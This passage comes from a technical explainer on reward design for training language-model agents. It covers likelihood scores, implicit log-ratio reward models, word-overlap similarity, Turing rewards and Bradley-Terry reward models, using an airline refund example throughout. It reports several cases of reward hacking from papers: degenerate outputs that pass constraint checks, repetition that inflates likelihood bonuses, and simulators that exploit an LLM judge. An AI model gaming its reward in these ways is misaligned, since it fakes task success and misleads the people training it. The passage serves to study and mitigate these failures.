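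Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, chose the mean probability for this reason. Their method trains models on general questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. It replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer and scores the attempt by the average probability of the reference tokens. They point out that a small change in one token's probability, from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), makes the product five times larger. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4 on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, when trained with the mean and 33.5 when trained with the product. On Minerva, a mathematics test, it scored 56.5 with the mean and 34.2 with the product.

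RLPR also subtracts the mean probability of the answer without reasoning and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Leaving this step out lowered scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva. If the advantages come from comparing attempts at the same task, the subtraction alone cancels out, so the benefit would have to come from the clipping. Clipping gives a score of zero to every attempt whose reasoning made the answer less likely.

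To check the score, Yu and colleagues had people label responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions, and measured how often each scorer ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. On the general questions, a rule-based checker did so 61% of the time and a specially trained verifier model 69%, and the mean probability beat the verifier by at least 20%. The rule-based checker mostly failed by rejecting correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

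The researchers also argue that a likelihood score is useful because it gives partial credit, since an answer of 199 is better than 1 when the right answer is 200. Adding their score to a rule-based one in a test on mathematics data had mixed results. Performance rose from 44.8 to 48.8 on TheoremQA but fell from 50.0 to 49.0 on Minerva. Partial credit is also not always appropriate, since a customer who is promised $199 and gets $180 has reason to complain even though the numbers are close.

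Rare tokens can also destabilise an agent's training. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that act on visual input. After each move, the model compared the situation before and after and scored every available action by how plausibly it had caused the change, and the reward was based on these scores. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a hazardous grid, rewarding the log-likelihood of the action taken brought the training success rate to about 0.53, but success varied widely because actions scored as improbable received huge penalties.

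A more stable version subtracted the score of the most plausible other action and divided the result by the range of the scale, so that no single event could dominate. With this reward the agent succeeded in 75% of evaluations, compared with 43% for a similar agent without it. The gain disappeared when the scoring model could see the agent's past actions, because it could then copy the action from the history instead of inferring it. An airline that scores by answer likelihood should likewise ensure that none of the agent's tools can return the employee's transcript.

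### Short answers and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in favour of likelihood scores. They trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets of tasks with long ones. The results for Qwen on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, were typical of the short-answer tasks:

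| Training signal | Success, always taking the likeliest token (%) | Success, sampling tokens (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |
| Probability of the answer | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| Imitating answers, no reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to the tokens of the reference answers. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/2, the same as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

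Training with likelihood scores, which need no checking program, matched or slightly beat pass/fail training when the model always wrote its most likely token. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state that every likelihood variant beat pass/fail training at the larger group size of 32 attempts. In their results, though, the two log scores did slightly worse than pass/fail training for Qwen on the second problem set, DeepScaleR. Each of these figures is an average of only two training runs.

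The ranking changes when the models sample tokens at random. The model trained on log-probability lost more than 12 points, while the one trained on pass/fail lost almost nothing. If a hopeless attempt lowers the probability of the answer from 0.01 to 0.001, the probability hardly changes, but its logarithm falls by 2.3. A log score therefore teaches the model to keep some probability on every plausible answer, which gives good perplexity but more wrong answers when sampling. This matters for agents, which often sample their actions and have to get many right in a row. Someone who trains the airline's agent on log-probability should test it with the sampling settings it will use with customers.

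The plain probability is unsuitable as a score for long answers. If each token of a 200-token answer has a typical log-probability of −1, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Every attempt then scores practically zero, as if all of them had failed. On a set of mathematical proofs, training Llama on the probability left its perplexity unchanged at 3.62, while training on the log-probability lowered it to 3.04 and training on the mean probability lowered it to 3.05.

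But imitating the proofs directly, without any reasoning, also reached 3.04. The model had matched that score by dropping most of its reasoning, which shrank from an average of 474 tokens to 9, including formatting marks. Before training, longer reasoning was correlated with a lower log-probability of the reference answer, so early updates favoured short reasoning. On short-answer tasks, the reasoning got shorter at first and then recovered its length, but on long-answer tasks it stayed short.

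The way the update works may partly explain this. The model being trained also computes the score, so the exact update has two parts. One reinforces reasoning that made the answer likely, and the other makes the reference answer itself more likely, just as imitation does. Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered whether the imitation part was overpowering the other, and first trained a model to write the answers after its reasoning. This kept the reasoning length stable, but the results still only matched imitation. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning also preserved the reasoning, but made the results worse. Earlier, Tang and colleagues eventually beat imitation on long answers with a related score, but they trained for about ten times as long.

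The long-answer results are also limited because perplexity was the only measure of success, and it is nearly the same quantity that training was improving. Nobody judged whether the answers were any better. For the airline, the safest use of answer likelihood is therefore to score a short, fixed part of the outcome, such as the refund amount and the booking's final status, rather than the employee's whole message.

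### Reading a reward out of a trained model

The implicit reward is the score for which a given policy would be best. Recovering it from the policy reverses the usual process of reinforcement learning, which uses a score to find the best policy.

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average of

r(y) − λ log [π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

over attempts y that the policy π writes, where r(y) is the score and π₀ is the starting policy. The first section stated, without proof, that the best policy is

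π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) over all possible attempts, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = λ log [π\*(y) ÷ π₀(y)] + λ log Z

Putting this expression for r(y) into the training objective turns the objective into

λ log Z − λ × (KL divergence of π from π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. The log ratio of this best policy to the starting policy equals the score, apart from a constant that is the same for every attempt at the task.

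The three customer messages from the first section confirm this. Light training, with λ = 0.1, raised the probability of the plain message from 49% to 78.4% and that of the gushing one from 2% to 8.7%. The implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.784/0.49) = 0.047 for the plain message and 0.1 × log(0.087/0.02) = 0.147 for the gushing one. The difference of 0.10 equals the gap between their proxy scores, 0.54 and 0.64. The calculation recovers the flawed proxy score, even though the plain message's true quality was much higher.

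Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use the same formula to build a reward model. They train a copy of a language model on attempts labelled right or wrong, so that its log ratio to the original is high for right attempts and low for wrong ones. This implicit reward model is separate from the agent and is used to score attempts, though it is still a language model and could also write them.

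A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens, and anyone can cut that sum at the boundaries between steps. Here is how it might look for three of the airline agent's steps, before multiplying by λ:

| Step | Probability under the starting policy | Probability under the reward model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
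| Opens the fare rules | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| Subtracts the $60 fee | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| Promises the customer $240 anyway | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.61 |
| Total | | | −0.67 |

The total is negative, as it should be for a failed attempt, and splitting it by step attributes the failure to the last step without step labels.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, after any step, the running total equals λ × log of the average of e^(final reward/λ) over all the ways the starting policy might finish the attempt. By definition, e^(final reward/λ) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete attempt. Averaging over the possible endings leaves the ratio for the part already written, because the reward model's probabilities for those endings add up to one. With a large λ, the running total is close to the average final reward, and with a small λ it approaches the highest final reward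 still possible. A step's reward is the change it makes to the running total.

In tests on MATH, implicit reward models were better at picking the best of several answers than the researchers' version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by generating many continuations from it and counting how many succeed. Collecting these step labels took about 39 times as much computation as training on final outcomes. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model's training data did not improve it further.

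### Log-ratio reward models on agent tasks

Unlike mathematics answers, an agent's attempts include web pages, search results and other text that the agent did not write. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of scorer on agent tasks that included shopping on a website, doing household chores in a text-based simulation and using tools. The scorers were an explicit reward model with a separate output that predicted a score for each step, an implicit reward model that used the log ratio, and an LLM judge with no special training. In each test, the agent made five attempts and the scorer picked one. The table compares the results with a single attempt in which the agent always chose the most likely next token.

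| | Single attempt | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks, original agent | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |
| Shopping, fine-tuned agent | 61.4 | 71.0 | 66.4 | 60.5 |
| Household chores, fine-tuned agent | 71.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 64.9 |
| Science experiments, fine-tuned agent | 66.6 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 62.3 |

The log ratio helped a fine-tuned agent on all three tasks that the reward models had trained on (shopping, chores and science experiments), and it matched the explicit model on chores. Across all nine tasks, six of which were new to the reward models, it gained only 2 points over a single attempt, while the explicit model gained almost 9. On some tasks the original agent did worse with the log ratio than with a single attempt, falling from 48.5 to 35.4 on science experiments. Sampled attempts may be worse on average than an attempt made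 of the likeliest tokens, so the drop doesn't prove that the scorer chose badly among them.

Some of the gap may come from the explicit model's richer training data. Xia and colleagues trained it on step values estimated by exploring many branches of each task, while the log-ratio model was trained only on complete attempts and their final scores. Choosing the best of five attempts is also only weak optimisation against a scorer. The calculation that gives about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 gives at most 0.8 nats for the best of five, so these results don't show how reliable any of the scorers would be if an agent trained against them for thousands of steps.

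### Surface wording and unfinished attempts

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same preference data and loss function. The explicit models calculated a score from the language model's internal representation of the response, and the implicit ones used the log-likelihood ratio. The researchers tested how often each kind ranked the better of two responses higher.

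The implicit models did worse than the explicit models when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into another language, and often also on ordinary test data. When the subject changed from general chat to mathematics and code, they did as well as the explicit models or better. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models depend more on the particular tokens in a response. Their analysis of training shows that raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. This can happen in the airline example because the probabilities must add up to one at the point where the model chooses between "partial" and "reduced", so raising the probability of one word leaves less for the others.

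A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has the harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model's 98.0%, but could not write a single correct route. This is possible because the implicit model's score depends only on the ratio of a route's likelihood after training to its likelihood before. Making a correct route twenty times as likely can separate it clearly from the wrong ones, but if its likelihood started at one in a billion, the model will still almost never write it.

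Dependence on surface wording is a serious weakness in agent training, because reinforcement learning changes the agent's wording as well as its actions.

Another problem with step rewards is that training on final outcomes constrains only their total, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. In the table of three steps above, log ratios of −1.61, +0.25 and +0.69 would also sum to −0.67 and fit the label equally well, but they would penalise the agent for opening the fare rules. The proof by Yuan and colleagues doesn't rule this out. It shows that the running total is a correct average of the final rewards that the model itself would assign to possible endings, so if the model is wrong about endings it has not seen, the running total is wrong too.

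To fix this, Gao and colleagues train the running total directly. They divide it by the number of tokens so far and train it, at every point in an attempt, to predict whether that attempt finally succeeded. A good step in a failed attempt is therefore labelled a failure, because the label records only how the attempt ended. If similar openings succeed in most other attempts, the model still learns from the labels together that the opening is promising.

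ProcessBench measures whether a scorer can find the step where a solution goes wrong. Among models with 0.6 billion parameters, two kinds of ordinary implicit reward model had F₁ scores of 27.8 and 25.4, while the new version scored 39.1. F₁ combines missed errors and false alarms, and its maximum here is 100. The new version's advantage was much smaller when the scorer only had to choose among complete answers, with an accuracy of 28.1% compared with 25.1% and 26.3% for the ordinary models. This fits the diagnosis, since the ordinary models had at least trained on complete answers.

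The improved step scores also helped in reinforcement learning, raising GRPO's average accuracy from 14.0% with one of the older implicit models to 16.3% with the new one. Gao and colleagues then scored the likely tokens that the agent could have written at each point as well as those it did write, using the log ratio of the reward model to the agent's current policy. This resembles the teacher ratio, with the reward model as the teacher, and it raised accuracy only slightly, to 16.7%. All of these gains come from mathematics, where a program can check every final answer. Even the new model is far from reliable at finding errors, so a developer who wants step rewards for an agent should compare a sample of them with a person's judgement of the same steps.

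### When training inflates the likelihood

An agent can also raise a likelihood score by writing predictable text. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* while trying to repair a different score. That score comes from a program that checks only whether a response meets a constraint added to the request, such as a required number of items. When the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it passed by replying with little more than "0 1 2 3 4".

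Training on such a check makes matters worse. Probability theory suggests what is missing. The best response to a request with a constraint is the one that maximises

log P(constraint met, given the response) + log P(response given the request alone)

The program covers only the left-hand term. An obvious fix is to add a bonus for the right-hand term, based on the response's average log-likelihood per token under the starting policy, with the constraint removed from the prompt. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, giving the bonus only to responses that satisfied at least one constraint. An LLM judge rated quality from 1 to 10.

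| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Mean log-likelihood | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Program's check only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Check plus likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Check plus bounded bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the check alone, the model learned to write short, odd responses that the starting policy would rarely have given. Adding the likelihood bonus made the responses much more probable and more than three times as long, but even worse. They were very repetitive, with only 18% of adjacent token pairs unique, compared with 71% before training.

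Repetition raises the score because the score is an average over tokens. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model gives each token in later repeats a high probability, which increases the average. Keeping the original 485 tokens and adding about 1,200 more with a typical probability of 0.7 would raise the mean log-likelihood from −1.50 to −0.68.

The bonus could never exceed 0.1, while the check was worth up to 1, and the rise in likelihood increased the bonus by only about 0.03. But the researchers trained with GRPO, which produces full-sized advantages even when all eight responses in a group pass the check and their scores differ only in the bonus. Giving a secondary score a low weight therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

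Yoon and colleagues fixed the problem by rewarding a range of likelihoods instead of the maximum. Before training, they have the starting policy answer each request twice, once with the constraint and once without it, and measure the likelihood of both answers given the request alone. A response that passes the check and falls between these two values earns a fixed bonus of 0.1. A response below this range keeps its score from the check but gets no bonus. A response more likely than the unconstrained answer scores zero, even if it passes the check, because it is probably repetitive. Quality fell to 3.51 without the upper limit and to 2.16 without the lower one.

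The bounded version kept quality at its original level but lost about two thirds of the improvement in meeting constraints. Some of that lost improvement wasn't real, because it came from responses that hardly answered the request. A stronger KL penalty did worse. At the strength needed to preserve quality, it raised the share of constraints met only from 22.2% to 23.0%. The upper limit also relies on the starting policy already answering the request well. If the airline's untrained agent usually writes vague messages, a range built from those messages could withhold the bonus from clearer ones.

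### Finding out what training changed

A log ratio can be useful even if no one trains on it. After reinforcement learning, the airline can run the agent's new transcripts through the starting policy and subtract its log-probability for each token from the trained policy's. The average total per transcript estimates the KL divergence, and the individual values show which tokens contribute to it. Summing the values by step makes them easier to read, because changes in style can spread small differences over many tokens.

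In the hard-trained agent from the first section, the probability of the gushing message rose from 2% to 86%, a log ratio of +3.76. Sorting the agent's messages by this ratio puts the gushing one at the top, where someone can read it.

The results of Yoon and colleagues show why a single average is not enough. Quality fell by roughly half both when the log-likelihood under the starting policy dropped to −5.91 and when it rose to −0.68. In all three pairs of released Olmo 3 models that they compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers and wrote text that was less likely under its predecessor. A large change in log-likelihood in either direction is a reason to read the transcripts.

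Actions the agent has stopped taking don't appear in its new transcripts, so the airline also has to score the starting policy's old transcripts with the trained agent. For the hard-trained agent, the largest change is in those old transcripts. The vague message fell from 49% to almost zero, giving it a log ratio of −10.2, while the plain, correct message has a log ratio of only −1.24. Losing the vague message was an improvement and the real damage was losing most of the plain ones, so the size of a ratio doesn't indicate how harmful a change is.

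## Scoring by similarity to a reference answer

Unlike a likelihood score, a similarity score needs no access to a model's probabilities, and often no model at all. Developers use similarity scores when they have good examples but no program that can check the result, such as when the result is a message to a customer or a summary of a meeting.

### Shared words and matching characters

The simplest similarity scores count shared words. Token F1 combines precision, the share of the attempt's words that also appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the attempt:

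F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in attempt + words in reference)

Suppose another of the airline's customers paid $140 under the same fare rules, so she is owed $80. The employee's nine-word closing message was "I have cancelled the booking and refunded 80 dollars". In one attempt, the agent writes the same sentence with "18" instead of "80". Eight words match, so F1 is 16/18, or 0.89. In another attempt, it writes "Your trip is off; the 80 dollars is on its way back". Only "the", "80" and "dollars" match, so F1 is 6/21, or 0.29, much lower than for the message with the wrong refund.

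Other scores take word order into account. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared words with the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of one to four adjacent words:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the attempt's n-word runs that also occur in the reference. The length penalty is 1 unless the attempt is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − reference length/attempt length). Edit similarity compares characters. Python's difflib version finds matching stretches of text, then divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both texts.

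| Score | "... refunded 18 dollars" (wrong) | "Your trip is off ..." (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 0.75 | near 0 |
| Edit similarity (difflib) | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Token F1 is common for short factual answers, ROUGE-L for summaries, BLEU for translations and edit similarity for code. All four are fast and give the same result every time, but none gives more weight to the words that matter.

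### What would repair the ranking

More reference answers would solve half of the problem. If the airline added a second reference worded like the informal message, that message would score close to 1, but the message with "18" would still score 0.89 against the original reference.

Giving more weight to the amount can reverse the order. If the amount counts as seven ordinary words, the wrong message scores 0.53 and the right one 0.55. But "The 80 dollars is non-refundable" then scores 0.69, higher than either.

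Embeddings help with paraphrase. The score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two texts, u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The informal message would probably score much higher, because it means nearly the same as the reference. The message with "18" would probably stay very close to the reference, because it shares the reference's subject, its tone and all but one of its words. BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words in context, has the same weakness. Embedding similarity suits tasks where wording varies freely and no single detail decides whether the answer is right.

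Researchers have used embeddings to reward agents that act on what they see, by comparing images with text. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli and colleagues (2023) used CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, to measure how similar an agent's view was to a written goal. They converted this similarity into a probability by comparing it with the view's similarity to other goals, and gave a reward of 1 only if the probability passed a threshold. Later systems often ask a vision-language model directly whether the agent has completed the task. *DigiRL* (2024), which trains agents to operate Android phones, does this using screenshots.

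For the airline, the best fix is an LLM judge that checks key points. The reference answer makes two points, that the booking is cancelled and that the refund is $80. The wrong message gets one right and the informal message gets both, so the judge ranks them correctly. The airline has to pay for a model call on every attempt, and the scores reflect the judge's biases. The judge also has to check each point separately, because a judge that rates only overall resemblance might miss the refund amount. A short program that extracts the amount would be cheaper, but that would be a pass/fail check.

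### Where similarity works

Despite these flaws, word overlap can be a good training score. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) began by testing whether BLEU agrees with people. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per request, BLEU chose the reply that the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Always choosing the longer reply matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6% for one with 27 billion.

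Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement. With references from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the replies. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same expression can be written in many ways.

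Chang and colleagues then trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. Their 5,000 training requests, mostly writing tasks, were the ones on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores in a pool of 50,000. An LLM judge scored the results on four sets of test requests, and the table gives the averages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, basic fine-tuning only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
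| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |

BLEU came close to the reward model on both Qwen models, slightly beat it on Llama, and was up to 48 times faster to compute. Random rewards gave poor results, which shows that the gains on the Qwen models came from BLEU and not simply from running GRPO. On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained model also gave more factually accurate answers than the models trained by imitation or with the reward model.

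The human comparison is less convincing. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of replies. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second co-author preferred the other model in 47.5% of cases.

Chang and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its replies with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so the model is unlikely to have learned the habit by matching them. The model trained with the reward model had a similar habit of writing "Sure!". All of these models trained for only one pass through 5,000 requests, so the results don't show what much longer training against BLEU would do.

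Code is another promising case, because a correct fix often has to change particular lines in a particular way. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports from public software projects. The model received a report and the full text of the relevant files, some of which needed no changes, and proposed an edit. A badly formatted edit scored −1. Any other edit scored between 0 and 1, according to its difflib similarity to the patch the project's developers had accepted. The researchers never ran the code during training, so they could use projects that would have been hard or impossible to set up for testing.

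They trained with GRPO for 1,600 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. To measure true success, they used SWE-bench Verified, in which tests decide whether an edit fixes a real bug. The model solved 41.0% of the problems, at the time the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. That figure relied on generating 500 edits per problem and using tests to pick one. A simpler comparison gave each model the right files and a single attempt:

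| Model | Correctly formatted edits (%) | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic solutions | 96.2 | 29.6 |
| Trained on patch similarity | 95.6 | 34.8 |

Much of the improvement over the original model came from learning the format, but the fine-tuned model learned the format just as well and still fixed fewer bugs. Training on patch similarity also raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 70.9% to 73.7% under lenient marking.

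Wei and colleagues also trained a version that earned a reward of 1 only for reproducing the accepted patch exactly. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and it fixed fewer bugs than the version trained with partial credit. Partial credit therefore gave the model something to learn from when exact matches were very rare. The researchers acknowledge that comparing text may discourage the model from finding different fixes that work equally well. Partial credit can also be far too high for code that is still broken. If a repair requires changing "if refund > fee" to "if refund >= fee", the unrepaired line has a difflib similarity of 0.97 to the repaired one.

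When an exact check exists, it is the better choice. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both kinds of score. Their similarity score was 0.6 × token F1 + 0.4 × ROUGE-L. The table shows accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K), a puzzle in which four numbers have to make 24 (Countdown) and harder mathematics (DeepMath):

| Training | GSM8K | Countdown | DeepMath |
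|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 68.3 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
| GRPO with word overlap | 64.0 | 45.1 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with an exact check | 73.5 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

Training with word overlap as the reward improved the model a lot, but accuracy was 9 to 13 points lower than with the exact check, and on GSM8K it was lower than with imitation. The gap was largest on Countdown, where a wrong expression can match the reference almost perfectly. For example, if the reference solution is (8 − 4) × (7 − 1), which equals 24, the expression (8 − 4) × (7 + 1) differs by one symbol but equals 32. On summaries of council meetings, where no exact check exists, GRPO with word overlap scored 62 out of 100 with an LLM judge, compared with 55 for imitation.

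### Why similarity guides agents poorly

*BLEUBERI* and *SWE-RL* trained models to produce a single reply or edit. An agent that acts over many steps has many more ways to succeed, and a reference transcript records only one of them.

Suppose the employee's transcript has six main actions: find the booking, read the fare rules, work out the refund, cancel the flight, start the payment and write to the customer. One attempt finds the booking, reads the rules, uses a combined tool that calculates the refund, cancels the flight and starts the payment, and then writes to the customer. Three of its four actions match the reference in order, so the F1 version of ROUGE-L gives it 0.60. Another attempt copies the employee but never starts the payment. All five of its actions match, so it scores 0.91. Training on these scores would teach the agent to avoid the better tool. The airline could reduce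 the damage by comparing only the final booking record and message, but the agent would then get no guidance about the steps.

Similarity scores also tend to fall in a narrow part of their range. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both English and Ukrainian. A reply with the right figure in both languages scored 0.18 on BLEU, and a reply with wrong figures scored 0.10. When good and bad replies score this close together, differences in wording can easily affect the score more than differences in substance.

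GRPO then magnifies those differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation. The alternative that Hernandez and colleagues propose computes the advantage of attempt i in a group of M as

advantage = M × e^(scoreᵢ/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(score/τ) over the group) − 1

Suppose two of eight attempts score 0.61 because of a lucky choice of words and the other six score 0.60. With τ = 0.3, the setting Hernandez and colleagues used for most tasks, the advantages would be only +0.025 and −0.008, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. Keeping the same word-overlap score but computing advantages this way raised accuracy from 64.0% to 71.0% on GSM8K and from 45.1% to 48.4% on Countdown. They attribute the improvement to spending less training on problems the model had nearly solved. Giving near-ties smaller advantages may also have helped.

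Magnifying small score differences can be useful when all eight attempts already use the employee's sentence and differ only in the amount. Attempts with "80" score 1 and those with any other amount score 0.89, and GRPO treats this gap like the difference between a pass and a fail. Before that point, an agent can score 0.89 by learning the sentence and guessing the amount, without opening the fare rules.

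A similarity score also doesn't show what differed. "I have cancelled your booking and refunded 80 dollars" has one word that isn't in the reference, "your", so its F1 is 0.89, the same as the message with the wrong refund. If both messages are in the same group, their tokens receive the same advantage.

### Imitating a customer

The airline might also want to train a user simulator, a model that plays the customer so that the agent can practise. A real customer could reply to the same message in many ways, which makes it hard to score the simulator well by similarity to a reference reply. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compared similarity with two other rewards for training user simulators.

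The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on two datasets. The chat data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people in 75 countries had with AI assistants. The Reddit data came from discussions in 14 Reddit forums, two of which the researchers reserved for testing. The model was given some of a person's earlier messages, a short description of the person's habits that another model had written from those messages, and the current conversation, and had to write the person's next message.

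All versions started from the same model, fine-tuned to imitate real replies, and continued with GRPO using four attempts per example. The rewards were:

- Similarity: an LLM judge rated from 0 to 1 how well the attempt captured the content of the real reply, with deductions for unsupported additions.
- Log-probability: the score was the average log-probability per token of the real reply, given the model's reasoning.
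- Turing reward: an LLM judge saw the attempt and the real reply in random order and rated, from 1 to 7, which one the person had written.

The similarity reward was adapted from HumanLM, an earlier user simulator by Wu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues describe HumanLM as rewarding similarity in psychological dimensions such as stance and emotion. Their baseline used a single overall rating, so the experiment doesn't test the full HumanLM method.

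The Turing reward still needs the real reply, but the attempt doesn't have to resemble it. A different question or a change of subject can score well if this person might plausibly have written it. On the judge's scale, 4 means that it can't tell the two apart and 7 means that it is certain the person wrote the model's reply. The reward was

(the smaller of the rating and 5, minus 1) ÷ 6

A rating of 4 therefore earned 0.5, and ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earned 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the rating because a reply that seems much more human than a real person's is probably exploiting the judge. They had seen this happen in preliminary experiments.

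In the main test, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and guessed which of two replies the user had written. Each figure below is the share of 600 guesses in which they picked the model's reply, with a 95% confidence interval. A model would score 0.50 if people couldn't tell its replies from the real ones.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 ± 0.061 | 0.41 ± 0.045 |
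| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.055 | 0.52 ± 0.049 |
| Turing reward | 0.57 ± 0.050 | 0.50 ± 0.051 |

On chat, the Turing reward did significantly better than similarity (p = 0.022). On Reddit, similarity scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.61), and both rewards did better than fine-tuning. The researchers left log-probability out of the human test because it had done worse than the other two in tests with an LLM judge, so there is no human evidence on how it compares.

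The chat result also raises a question about the cap. People picked the model's reply more often than the real one (a win rate of 0.57, with an interval that excludes 0.50). The cap was supposed to discourage this, although a rating of 5 still earned more than a rating of 4.

An LLM judge favoured the Turing reward more clearly, rating it best on both datasets and finding no significant benefit from similarity training over fine-tuning. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was a different model from the one used in training, but it rated replies on the same criteria that the Turing reward had trained the model to meet. Human raters disagreed with it about Reddit, where their ratings showed similarity training raising the win rate from 0.41 to 0.52. But they also found the Reddit comparisons harder and were usually less accurate than Claude at spotting the real reply, so neither test is conclusive.

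Similarity to the real reply was low even for the best simulators. One version trained on the Turing reward averaged 4.7% on chat and 3.3% on Reddit, about the same as models trained directly on similarity. On conversations where people were trying to complete a specific task, the chat-trained simulators reached about 32% with either reward. People in such conversations probably have fewer plausible things to say next, which makes a single reference more useful. GPT-5, which had no special training as a simulator, scored well on similarity on Reddit, probably because its long replies covered more of the real reply's points, but those long replies also made it easier to identify as a machine.

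The Turing reward suits the simulated customer better than the airline's agent. Plausibility is a sensible target for a customer's next message, which has no single right answer. But the agent has to get the refund right, and a message promising the wrong amount, such as 18 dollars, can sound exactly like one from an experienced employee.

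## Training a reward model, and what it gets wrong

A reward model can score a message without a reference answer. The airline could show its staff pairs of messages, ask which is better, and train a model to predict their choices.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers have a language model write two replies to the same request, and an annotator (a person or an LLM judge) picks the better one. After collecting many comparisons, they take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a single number.

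To connect these numbers to the annotators' choices, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), it turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) ÷ [e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)]

The loss for each pair is the negative log of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Log-ratio reward models can use the same loss.

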